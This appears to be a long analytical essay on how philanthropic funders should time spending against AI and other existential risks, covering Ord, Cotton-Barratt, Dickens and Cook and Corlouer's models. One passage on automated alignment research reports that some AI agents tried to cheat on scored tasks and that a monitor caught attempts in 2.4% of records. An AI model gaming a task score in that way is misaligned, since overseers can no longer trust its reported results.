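When the fund earns interest, a lower rate of decay is enough to remove the advantage of spending early. For the funder who earns 5% over 20 years of constant danger, a dollar left until year t grows to e^(0.05t) dollars. If the fund is small enough for protection to be proportional to spending, and protection decays at rate δ, each of those dollars buys the equivalent of (1 − e^(−δ(20−t)))/δ years of full protection. Without decay, spending everything at the start gives 26% more protection than equal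 annual payments. That advantage disappears when decay reaches about 8% a year. At 10% a year, equal payments give about 4% more protection than spending everything at the start, and the best time to spend everything at once is around year 9.

AI progress may be a better measure than time of how quickly AI safety research loses value. In one version of Gan's model, knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable, so a year of rapid progress can make more of it obsolete than several slow years. A mathematical result about AI systems in general might survive such a year better than a method fitted to one model's quirks.

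### Ord's case for doing different work at different times

The formulas so far treat a unit of work as equally productive whenever someone does it. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, found that the effect of timing on the value of an hour's work depends on the kind of work.

The main reason Ord gives for delay is nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early work on a particular threat is more likely to be misdirected. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another risk was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific problems was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, partly because better tools would make it easier. That figure is a judgement, not an estimate from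 data.

Course setting, or working out which direction to take, is best done early. Ord gives the example of a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists. A correction improves all the effort that follows, so it is more valuable when more effort is still to come, much as lasting protection is more valuable when more of the hazard is still to come.

The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. A student who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits in every later year. Ord also counts gaining political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement. The category covers only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

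Growth is work that increases the amount of work other people do later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and a cause can grow faster than that by recruiting people, until the most easily interested have joined. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. Compounding alone would take 25 years at 20% a year to produce that return. In 2014 Ord expected to have about that long, since surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. A movement that stops growing after ten years at 20% gets only a sixfold return. Rapid growth can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

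Some research has serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start, which is a reason to begin deep technical research early, though only early enough to finish the sequence. Ord was least certain of this consideration and noted that examples from business involved delays of at most a couple of years.

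Ord concluded that the following decade should contain more course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. This is consistent with the two-decade example, where lasting work belongs at the beginning, because the value of early research is its chance of being useful multiplied by the hazard still ahead. If early research is a tenth as useful as later research, waiting is better unless more than nine-tenths of the hazard passes in the meantime. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later, so a ten-year delay would have given up little protection.

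Less time now remains. By March 2026 Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and he put the chance of it coming within five years at about one in five. On the 2014 schedule, it is now time for more direct research.

### Early work on the wrong problem

Ord argues that some resources keep their value whichever danger turns out to matter. Money, political influence and supporters can all go to whatever final steps prove necessary, so early effort should go disproportionately into building them. This is his reply to the objection that nearsightedness counts against all early work, since preparation may be as badly aimed as research if nobody knows which danger will matter.

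An unspent reserve of money or influence does not reduce any hazard, so a funder who builds one is less protected if the danger comes early. The reserve may also go unused, because a movement might disband or its members might lose interest first, as a commenter on Ord's essay pointed out in 2014.

The commenter also defended doing some research straight away, arguing that concrete work teaches researchers things that abstract planning does not, and that a movement needs good work to attract people who want to do more of it. Ord partly agrees, since early research can show whether a risk is credible and can give a subject enough academic standing to bring in many more researchers. He counts these as benefits to course setting and growth, and would choose early projects that offer them. The two disagree about how many research projects have such benefits, which a funder has to judge case by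 case.

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reopened the discussion by asking whether the past decade's resources had gone to the right work. One commenter, Mjreard, thought more should have gone into community growth and less into research, because the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. There were too few replies to show whether Ord's advice was right.

### Better tools as a reason to wait

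Ord's remark about better tools has become more important because AI now does some safety research itself. If waiting for such help makes each unit of lasting work m times as productive, the wait is worthwhile for a funder when more than 1/m of the present hazard will still be ahead. A doubling of productivity justifies waiting if more than half the hazard will remain, and a tenfold increase if more than a tenth will. With a constant hazard rate over 20 years, a funder could wait up to 10 years for the doubling and up to 18 for the tenfold increase. Interest and the decay of early work would both lengthen these waits.

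METR (2026), a research organisation, asked technical workers how AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". According to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), the 349 respondents reported a median threefold change in speed but a 1.4-fold to twofold change in value. Value is the relevant measure of how much more productive research has become, but these figures may be overstated because people were judging their own work. Respondents came from software, academia and management as well as research, so the figures don't isolate safety work.

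Direct experiments give larger gains on narrower tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the AI model Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weaker AI to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though it had not been developed on either, but it did not improve a full-scale commercial model by a statistically significant amount.

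The cost matters as much as the score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment work. If a funder can buy competent research at $22 an hour, it no longer has to find and train a specialist for each project. Returns to spending within a year would then diminish more slowly, which would also increase the gain from choosing the right year.

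A second set of experiments, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, covered ten common failures, including deception and flattery. Claude found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Its methods for deception closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours the AI, which could test and revise its methods more than 150 times in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

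This time the agents also did well on a commercial model, closing 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in 60 hours. That is close to the 72% that Anthropic's own training achieved in the released version. The result is better than the failed transfer in April, but the two tests used different problems, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

Both studies used problems with a score that an AI could try to raise. Many safety problems have no such score, and people still have to check the results. Some agents in the April study tried to cheat, and a monitor found attempts in 2.4% of about 1,600 records from the August study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds progress towards aligned AI. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a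 safety researcher describes a step change in the usefulness of AI agents over six months, but expects them to help more with experiments than with conceptual work. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for experimental research than for the theory researchers use to decide which experiments to run.

AI also speeds up the development of more dangerous AI. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer measures of success and depend more on engineering. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a highly uncertain model. If it is right, much of the hazard could come before the best safety tools arrive, and the test above would favour earlier work. The post recommends building tools and benchmarks for automated safety research now, which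 is growth in Ord's sense.

The same disagreement appears in advice to large donors. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. By then, investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI workers could fill the jobs that organisations now struggle to hire for. But MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, a process that no amount of AI labour can speed up. If so, serial depth would limit donors as well as researchers.

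Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* treats that worry as a reason to give much more now. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a grant-making programme, proposes 30 to 50%. New organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice in judging them. Both sides favour spending now on whatever will make later giving more effective, but MacAskill considers this separate from ordinary grants, while Manifund thinks the two largely overlap.

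Some preparation also has to happen before the arrival of AI that might have helped with it. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people cannot always leave problems such as new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracy to future AI systems. In those cases, the productivity gains from AI come too late to justify waiting, however large they are.

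## Catastrophes with an unknown date, and efforts that must reach a threshold

Waiting for better tools helps only if they are ready before the danger arrives. In most of the examples so far, the danger had a known date or was spread over a known period. Nobody knows when AGI or the next engineered pandemic will arrive, and this uncertainty affects the value of money that a funder holds back.

### An uncertain date works like a discount rate

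Suppose a funder is preparing for a single event, such as the arrival of AGI. The preparations last until the event, and money is useless afterwards. λ is the chance per year that the event arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Unlike a hazard rate, λ includes arrivals that do not end in catastrophe.

A dollar spent today helps whenever the event comes. A dollar held for t years at interest rate r grows to e^(rt) dollars, but it helps only if the event has not come in the meantime, which has a chance of e^(−λt). If returns are proportional, the dollar held is therefore worth

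e^((r−λ)t)

times as much as a dollar spent now. With 5% interest and a 10% annual chance of arrival, ten years of waiting increases the money by 65% but leaves only a 37% chance of being in time, so the dollar keeps 61% of its value. If the annual chance is 2%, the dollar is worth 135% of what it was. Waiting breaks even when λ equals r.

Cotton-Barratt points out that some other disaster might come first and make the preparations worthless. The yearly chance of that adds to λ. The same discount applies to slow projects, even if they start today. Ord's example is a book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late, which still has 80% of its expected value.

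How heavily to discount depends on when money stops being useful. MacAskill and Davidson argue in the Forethought podcast that donors can still spend well during the intelligence explosion. If they are right, λ should measure the chance that the explosion has ended, and the discount is smaller.

With proportional returns and a constant λ, the funder should spend everything at once if λ is above r and hold the money for ever if λ is below r. Diminishing returns within each year make the best plan much less extreme. The effectiveness of spending at date t in the earlier formula for the best schedule is now the chance that the event has not yet arrived, so spending should change by (r−λ)/(1−η) a year. For η = 0.5 and 5% interest, spending should fall by 10% a year if λ is 10%, and rise by 6% a year if λ is 2%. Over 20 years, these schedules produce only 3.5% and 1.5% more useful preparation,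 respectively, than equal annual payments.

### When the chance of arrival changes

If λ varies, the value of a dollar held until date t is e^(rt−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) is λ added up from now until t. Money held gains value in years when λ is below the interest rate r and loses value in years when λ is above it. A funder who expects λ to start low and keep rising should wait until λ reaches r. If λ starts high and then falls, spending now is usually better, although waiting could make up for the early losses if λ stays low for long enough.

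Real forecasts vary in this way. Ord gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of transformative AI, with a median of 2038. That implies a λ of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6.5% from then until 2038, and less than 2% on average after that. He gave the same median in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

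Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks sooner. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. The table applies 5% interest to both forecasts, starting in March 2026.

| Forecast | Money held until | Chance the event has not arrived | Value of a dollar held |
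|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2029 | 90% | $1.05 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50% | $0.91 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 | 72% | $0.83 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2033 | 37% | $0.52 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2037 | 24% | $0.41 |

A delay of a few years makes little difference on Ord's forecast but substantially reduces expected value on Kokotajlo's. The assumption that returns are proportional to spending fails when the calculation is extended to 100 years. Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance that the event will still not have happened by then, when a dollar would have grown to $148, for an expected value of nearly $15. But a funder can't prepare 148 times as well for the same event, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

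### Cotton-Barratt's case for earlier work

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt argued for doing more research on specific risks early, in reply to Ord's advice to leave most of it until later. The argument has three premises: the date of the risk is uncertain, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will work on the risk in future.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in forty, and other people will have done 100 units of safety work by the earlier date and 1,000 by the later one. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra unit is proportional to one over the total. A unit done today helps in both cases, so its expected value is ½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/1,000, or 0.0055. A unit done in year 20 is too late if AGI arrives in ten years, so its expected value is only 0.0005.

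Today's unit is therefore worth 11 times as much. With proportional returns it would be worth only twice as much, and waiting would be justified because 20 years of interest at 5% multiplies money by 2.7. With the same numbers, a unit that helps only in the early case is worth more than one that helps only in the late case, and it would still be worth slightly more if early arrival had just a 10% chance.

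Cotton-Barratt's first explicit model compares work on AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work on AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years after 2015. Let p be the probability of each case, n the relevance of work done now compared with work done close to the date, and R the total resources that the problem will eventually receive. The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, is

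p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × R(later)/R(soon).

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. The second model assumes instead that each field grows exponentially from the work already done, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the event arrives. With logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whatever the date. The comparison then depends on the ratio of probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that people had done about three times as much work on the later case. Multiplying the probability ratio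 of 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work had roughly similar value, with weak support for doing more work on the case where the catastrophe comes soon. He also suspected that people avoid work on that case because it will probably look wasted afterwards. Ord accepted the argument in a note added to the 2014 essay and said the effect can be large.

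The estimates varied so much that, in the first model, combining everyone's lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success instead grew with the square root of total resources, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2 and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable.

Forecasts have changed since 2015, too. Kokotajlo's forecast puts 63% of the probability before January 2033, well inside Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period. If the two cases were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, both models would favour the soon case, by factors of 15 and 3. But the other medians have probably changed, because far more people now work on AI that might arrive soon.

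### Whether more people will come later

For AI safety, the third premise has held up well so far. By rough counts, about 400 people worked full time in the field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, though some of the increase may reflect more complete counting. At three leading machine-learning conferences, AI safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so much of the growth is coming from outside the original community.

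Growth like this has a large effect under logarithmic returns. If the total amount of work done grows by 20% a year, an extra unit today is worth about 20 times as much for an event in year 5 as for one in year 20. Without growth, the extra unit is still worth less for a later event, because more work accumulates before it, but the difference is smaller.

A funder's own resources can grow too. Using simple models, Michael Dickens found in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020) that giving later looks better when nobody else is spending and the movement is not growing. If other people's spending or the movement grows, the case for giving now gets stronger. Manifund expects other people's money to grow faster. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, $100 billion a year of future donations,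 also held in AI shares, could grow tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of the total.

Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that early scenarios receive less attention but gives several reasons not to favour them automatically. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and longer timelines would give its money, staff and understanding more time to grow. The note also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027. Someone working on the earlier scenario would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to have as much effect as a one-point reduction in the later one.

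Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may meet that condition, because they can start work immediately. It sees less urgency for funders to spend large sums, because projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. The money would probably go further if there were more time to hire and train people.

Attention to a risk can also decline. Ord warns that if many years pass without transformative AI, the public may regard warnings about it as discredited, and those who gave them may lose influence. He also thinks professionals who work on AI risk already favour early scenarios strongly, perhaps too strongly, while governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival. The neglect that supported Cotton-Barratt's conclusion in 2015 may therefore have disappeared among these professionals but persisted in governments and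 academia.

### Efforts that must reach a threshold

Cotton-Barratt's argument relies on each extra unit of work achieving less than the one before. That is false for the early units if success requires a minimum amount of preparation. For example, a factory for protective equipment produces no masks until it is finished.

Cotton-Barratt describes a one-off problem as having a difficulty D, the amount that must be spent to solve it, with any smaller amount achieving nothing. If nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten, returns are still roughly logarithmic, because the threshold could be almost anywhere. The funder therefore has no reason to aim for a particular total.

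The threshold matters when people know roughly where it is. For instance, a project may combine a puzzle of unknown difficulty with routine work that costs 1,000 units, so no smaller budget can succeed. If D probably lies near a known value, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, with returns that rise at first and then diminish. Cook and Corlouer also use an S-shaped curve in their model of AI safety spending.

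For a numerical example, let the chance of success after spending x million dollars be

x⁴/(x⁴ + 50⁴).

The first $10 million gives a 0.2% chance. Raising spending from $40 million to $50 million adds 21 percentage points, and raising it from $90 million to $100 million adds only 3.

Now suppose the event is equally likely to come in either of two decades, and a change of technology makes all preparation from the first decade useless in the second. Any preparation the funder pays for in a decade is complete before the event could come in that decade, and unspent money earns no interest.

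| Total budget | Chance of success, half in each decade | Chance of success, everything in one decade |
|---|---|---|
| $60m | 11% | 34% |
| $100m | 50% | 47% |
| $200m | 94% | 50% |

With $60 million, spending evenly leaves the funder too far below the threshold in both decades. Concentrating the money in one decade leaves nothing for the other but triples the overall chance of success. With $200 million, the funder can pass the threshold in both decades, so spending evenly is much better. A steady schedule is therefore a poor choice for a small budget near a threshold, though it may be the best choice for a large budget against the same danger.

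If preparation lasts, a steady schedule eventually reaches the threshold, but perhaps too late. Suppose the funder has $100 million and the event is equally likely to come at the end of any of the next ten years. Spending everything at the start gives a 94% chance of success, compared with 51% for spending $10 million a year. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of total spending, reaching the same 94% at $100 million, the steady schedule would give 67%. The steady schedule does worse with a threshold because the first few payments provide almost no protection.

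A threshold can also justify waiting. Suppose a funder has only $30 million, earns 5% interest, and faces a 10% annual chance that the event arrives. If returns were proportional to spending, it should spend immediately. On the S-shaped curve, spending now gives an 11% chance of success. Waiting about ten years, until the fund reaches $50 million, gives a 50% chance if the event has not yet arrived, which has a probability of 36%. The overall chance of success is therefore 18%, the highest for any single spending date. This assumes that the funder is alone. The threshold applies to everyone's combined effort, so if a small donor gives to a large field, others may already have passed it.

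### Dickens's model of AI timelines

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, combined an unknown date with an unknown threshold. AGI arrives at some point in the next two centuries. If donors have paid for enough safety research by then, it is friendly, and otherwise everyone dies. The model has six inputs:

- the starting capital;
- the rate of return on investments;
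- the median amount of research spending required;
- the standard deviation of that amount;
- the median date of AGI;
- the standard deviation of that date.

Both uncertain quantities follow log-normal distributions, so each is as likely to fall below half its median as to exceed twice its median, and has some chance of being much larger. All donors act together and choose once per decade how much of their capital to spend. They maximise expected welfare, which is the logarithm of their remaining capital if AGI is friendly and zero if it is not.

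The best plan is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the current decade, then spend about 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year, within a few decades of the median date. If the median date passes without AGI, spending falls, because under a log-normal distribution a long wait suggests that the remaining wait may also be long.

| Median time until AGI | Best spending rate |
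|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | At most 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The middle row uses surveys available in 2021, which gave a median date of around 2050. Dickens described ten years as "very short", but ten years is now close to the 12 that Ord expected in March 2026 and more than twice Kokotajlo's estimate of four.

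Shorter timelines lead to faster spending, but the rate never exceeds 5% a year, mainly because money left over after AGI has value in the model. Spending was far higher in an earlier version, which only minimised the risk of extinction. With low investment returns and short timelines, its schedule used the entire remaining budget at a single point, usually during or just before the decade of greatest risk. Dickens changed the objective because the earlier version assumed that money had no other use, which made high spending on safety unsurprising.

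William Kiely objected in a comment that leftover money would matter very little if friendly AGI secured an enormous future, so donors should maximise the chance of friendly AGI, as Bostrom's maxipok rule suggests. With 1,000 units of capital left, the logarithm is 6.9, and doubling the capital raises it to 7.6. A funder with the logarithmic objective would therefore accept a fall in the chance of survival from 50% to about 45% to double its remaining money. The result also depends on the unit of capital, since counting the same money in thousands would change the logarithm. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI and that the new objective was not necessarily more accurate. Kiely's version is the better guide for a funder whose goal is survival, so such a funder should give little weight to the 5% ceiling.

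The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so donors never have to build up a field in advance. This makes waiting look easier than it is. When a commenter asked about labour, Dickens tried a variation in which the field starts with 1% of the labour required and can grow by 20% a year through recruitment. The best plan was then to only build capacity until 2050, and after that to put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens was unsure that he had modelled this correctly, but the result shows, as Ord's essay did, how a distant threshold favours growth over research.

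By 2026 Dickens was using much shorter timelines. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) starts from the rule that a donor who knew the date of the singularity, the point after which money no longer matters, would give the same amount every year until then. If the singularity is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor spreads half of the money over five years and the other half over ten. This means giving 15% of starting wealth a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution whose median is seven years, the donor gives around 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

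The rule is simple but close to optimal. If each year's output grows with the square root of spending and lasts until the singularity, the best schedule in the two-date example is to spend 16% a year and then 4%.

Dickens leaves investment returns out of this model and says that including his usual assumption of 5% would barely change it. A commenter thought that funds specialising in AI might return 50 to 100% a year, which would make waiting worthwhile even on Kokotajlo's forecast. Dickens answered that a few very good years are no reason to expect more, and that shares with unusually high returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Dickens and the commenter disagree about r far more than Ord and Kokotajlo disagree about λ, so the expected return may matter more than the date of AGI for a donor who can buy into such funds.

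## A calculation for funders of AI safety: Cook and Corlouer's model

Dickens's models treat safety work as one quantity that money buys. In October 2022 Cook and Corlouer published a more detailed calculation, which separates research from influence over AI developers. In it, both lose value over time, and influence becomes more expensive to acquire. They concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. By their estimate, funders were then spending at most 3%.

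### From money to the chance of success

In the model, one funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. It spends x_R a year on research and x_I a year on influence, and the rest of its capital, M, grows at rate r(t):

dM/dt = r(t)·M − x_R − x_I

Research, R, is a stock of technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence, I, is a stock too, and ranges from personal connections with AI developers to legislation. With the paper's main inputs, the two stocks change as follows:

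dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

dI/dt = c(t)·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

The returns exponents, the powers to which spending is raised, are 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence. Spending is measured in millions of dollars, so $200 million a year adds 4.9 units of research a year, and $400 million adds 6.0. Research loses only 3% of its value each year, while influence loses half in 2.8 years because the developers a funder knows may fall behind and new ones may appear.

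The factor I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for a funder who already has some, since a good reputation helps win trust. The factor c(t) represents competition from others who want to shape AI. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (0.6·R^0.3 + 0.4·I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

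This formula makes the two stocks poor substitutes for each other, since safety techniques achieve little if no developer adopts them. Ten units of each give a preparedness of 10, but 20 units of research with no influence give only 3.6.

The chance of success if AGI arrives at date t is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that date:

Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. The user of the model also gives two points on a forecast for AGI, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, and the model fits a log-normal distribution p(t) to them. The funder then maximises

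U = ∫ p(t)·Q(t)·e^(−0.02t) dt.

The 2% discount rate accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless. It gives a success in 2100 about a fifth of the weight of a success in 2022. Money left over when AGI arrives has no value in this model, whereas it did in Dickens's 2021 model.

### Finding the best schedule

The calculation uses optimal control theory, which gives each stock a value at each date: how much one more unit of it would add to U. Call these values v_M for money and v_R for research. At the optimum, the last dollar spent on research must add as much as a dollar saved, which gives

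x_R = (0.3·v_R/v_M)^(1/0.7).

This is the earlier formula for the best schedule, x ∝ (w/p)^(1/(1−η)), with v_R as the effectiveness of spending and v_M as the present price of a dollar. The price falls at the rate capital grows. But the funder cannot know the effectiveness in advance, because the value of more research depends on how much research and influence the schedule will produce.

That makes the problem too hard to solve by hand. The funder knows its stocks at the start, but it knows the value of extra money or research only at the end, when that value is zero. A numerical routine therefore adjusts a whole trial schedule until it fits the conditions at both ends. The best schedule meets these conditions, but so can a schedule that is only better than others close to it. With an S-shaped curve, for example, spending fast to reach the steep part and saving to reach it later might both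 meet them. Cook and Corlouer take steps to avoid settling on a schedule that isn't the best, but warn that the routine does not always find the best one.

### The inputs

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook alone chose their values and says, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." The table gives the main inputs.

| Input | Value used | Cook's 90% range |
|---|---|---|
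| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of capital at first | 20% a year | 5–40% |
| Growth of capital in the long run | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Yearly loss of research | 3% | 1–20% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |

The initial growth rate of 20% is based on the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, which rose from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. The long-run rate of 8.5% is the historical return on shares in large American companies. Most of the fall from the initial rate to the long-run rate happens within ten years.

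### Gains over spending 4% a year

Cook and Corlouer compare their best schedules with a funder who spends 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence every year, for ever. They report nine cases, which combine three forecasts of when AGI will arrive with three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrives immediately, the chance of success is 25% at the easy level, 10% at the medium level and 4% at the hard level. To raise that chance to 50%, the funder needs 5.5 more units of preparedness at the easy level, 22 at the medium level and 64 at the hard level.

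| Median AGI date | Gain, easy case | Gain, medium case | Gain, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These are relative improvements in U. The gains are smaller in the hard cases because no affordable schedule gets far up the curve.

The paper's text does not always match this table. The summary gives a gain of 15 to 50%, but no case in the table reaches 40% and five of the nine are clearly below 15%. The introduction gives 18 to 40%, and a later passage gives about 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, where the table has 14.9%. Another version of the text gives 5 to 35%, which fits the table better. The table is the safer guide because it shows which case each number belongs to.

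Even the table's figures are lower bounds. The search may have missed the best schedule, and the calculation follows the 4% rule indefinitely but the optimised schedule only until 2100. On the forecast with a 2050 median, there is about a 14% chance that AGI arrives after 2100, and the calculation counts success after that date only for the 4% rule. The true gain in the hard 2050 case could therefore be noticeably larger than 1.55%.

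The best spending rates for 2022 to 2030 are all above 4%. With a 2030 median, they average about 25% of capital a year in the easy case, 30% in the medium case and 35% in the hard case. With a 2040 median, they are about 18%, 12% and 8%. With a 2050 median, they are about 15%, 10% and 5%, though figures of 6.5% and 9% also appear in the text for the hard 2050 case.

Saving can be better even for a funder with a 2030 median if success is now very unlikely, a few decades of work could reach the steep part of the curve, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. The funder with $30 million in the threshold example did better by waiting for the same reason. Conversely, a funder with a 2050 median may need to spend quickly if influence is essential and about to become expensive.

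### How much of the gain is timing

Some of the gain over the 4% rule comes simply from spending more. Under that rule, the share of the original fund's value still unspent after T years is e^(−0.04T), whatever the growth rate. The next table compares this with a funder who spends only the returns, keeping its capital constant.

| Median AGI date | Unspent by then, 4% rule | Unspent by then, returns only |
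|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 76% | 36% |
| 2040 | 51% | 14% |
| 2050 | 34% | 6% |

The 4% rule leaves three-quarters of the fund's value unspent at the median date in the three 2030 cases. The optimised schedule's gains over the rule are also by far the largest in two of these cases.

Spending only the returns is a fairer baseline, and Cook and Corlouer estimate that the best schedule generally scores 5 to 15% more than this baseline. For medium difficulty and a 2030 median, the best schedule scores 39.3% more than the 4% rule. If it scores at most 15% more than spending the returns, then moving from the 4% rule to spending the returns raises the score by at least 21%. In that case, more than half of the 39.3% gain comes from spending at a higher rate, which requires no optimisation.

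When a funder spends the returns, however, the dollar amount falls over time. With these inputs it starts at $800 million a year, drops to about $400 million after ten years and levels off at $340 million. Most of the best schedules also spend more in the early years, which may be why this one does fairly well. Cook and Corlouer do not compare the best schedule with equal yearly payments that use up the fund, or with the best fixed percentage in each case. When Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best fixed percentage was only 4 to 6%, so the case against 4% is weaker for a funder who is unsure of the inputs.

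One of the comparisons also looks doubtful. The paper gives the hard 2030 case as an example of a 15% gain over spending the returns, but the gain over the 4% rule there is only 12.3%. These figures imply that spending 4% beats spending the returns in a case where the best schedule spends 35%. This is possible, but surprising enough to suggest that the two figures came from different runs or that the routine missed a better schedule.

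### What the gain is worth in money

The first section treated a 15% gain as equivalent to having about a third more money. The paper's results for a wider range of budgets can be used to convert other gains in the same way.

| Starting capital | Score | Compared with $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 0.092 | −71% |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | −31% |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | – |
| $4.4 billion | 0.332 | +5% |
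| $6 billion | 0.386 | +22% |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | +111% |

When capital is around $4 billion, the score rises roughly with the square root of capital. Raising the score 5% through better timing is therefore worth about as much as having 11% more capital, and raising it 39% is worth about as much as doubling the capital.

However, these runs do not exactly match any of the nine cases. They appear to use the model's default success curve, which starts at 10% and has a steepness of 0.15, while the medium case has a steepness of 0.10. Extra money raises the chance of success less on the flatter curve, so it takes more money to match a given gain from timing. With a rough correction, the 14.9% gain is equivalent to having about 45% more capital, rather than a third more.

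Value for money would have to change a lot to explain gains of this size, because the formula from the second section gives small gains when the returns exponent is 0.3. For timing alone to be worth 11% more money, value for money has to change about fourfold over the period. The change has to be about tenfold for timing to be worth a third more money, and at least thirtyfold for it to be worth twice the money.

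If the median date for AGI is 2040, a dollar of capital held from 2022 until then grows to about $7.40. There is a 50% chance that AGI has not arrived by that date, and discounting reduces the value by a further 29%. Research therefore becomes roughly 2.6 times better value, before allowing for the shorter time it would have to help. The price of influence can eventually rise thirtyfold. Changes like these could plausibly produce a timing gain of 5 to 15%.

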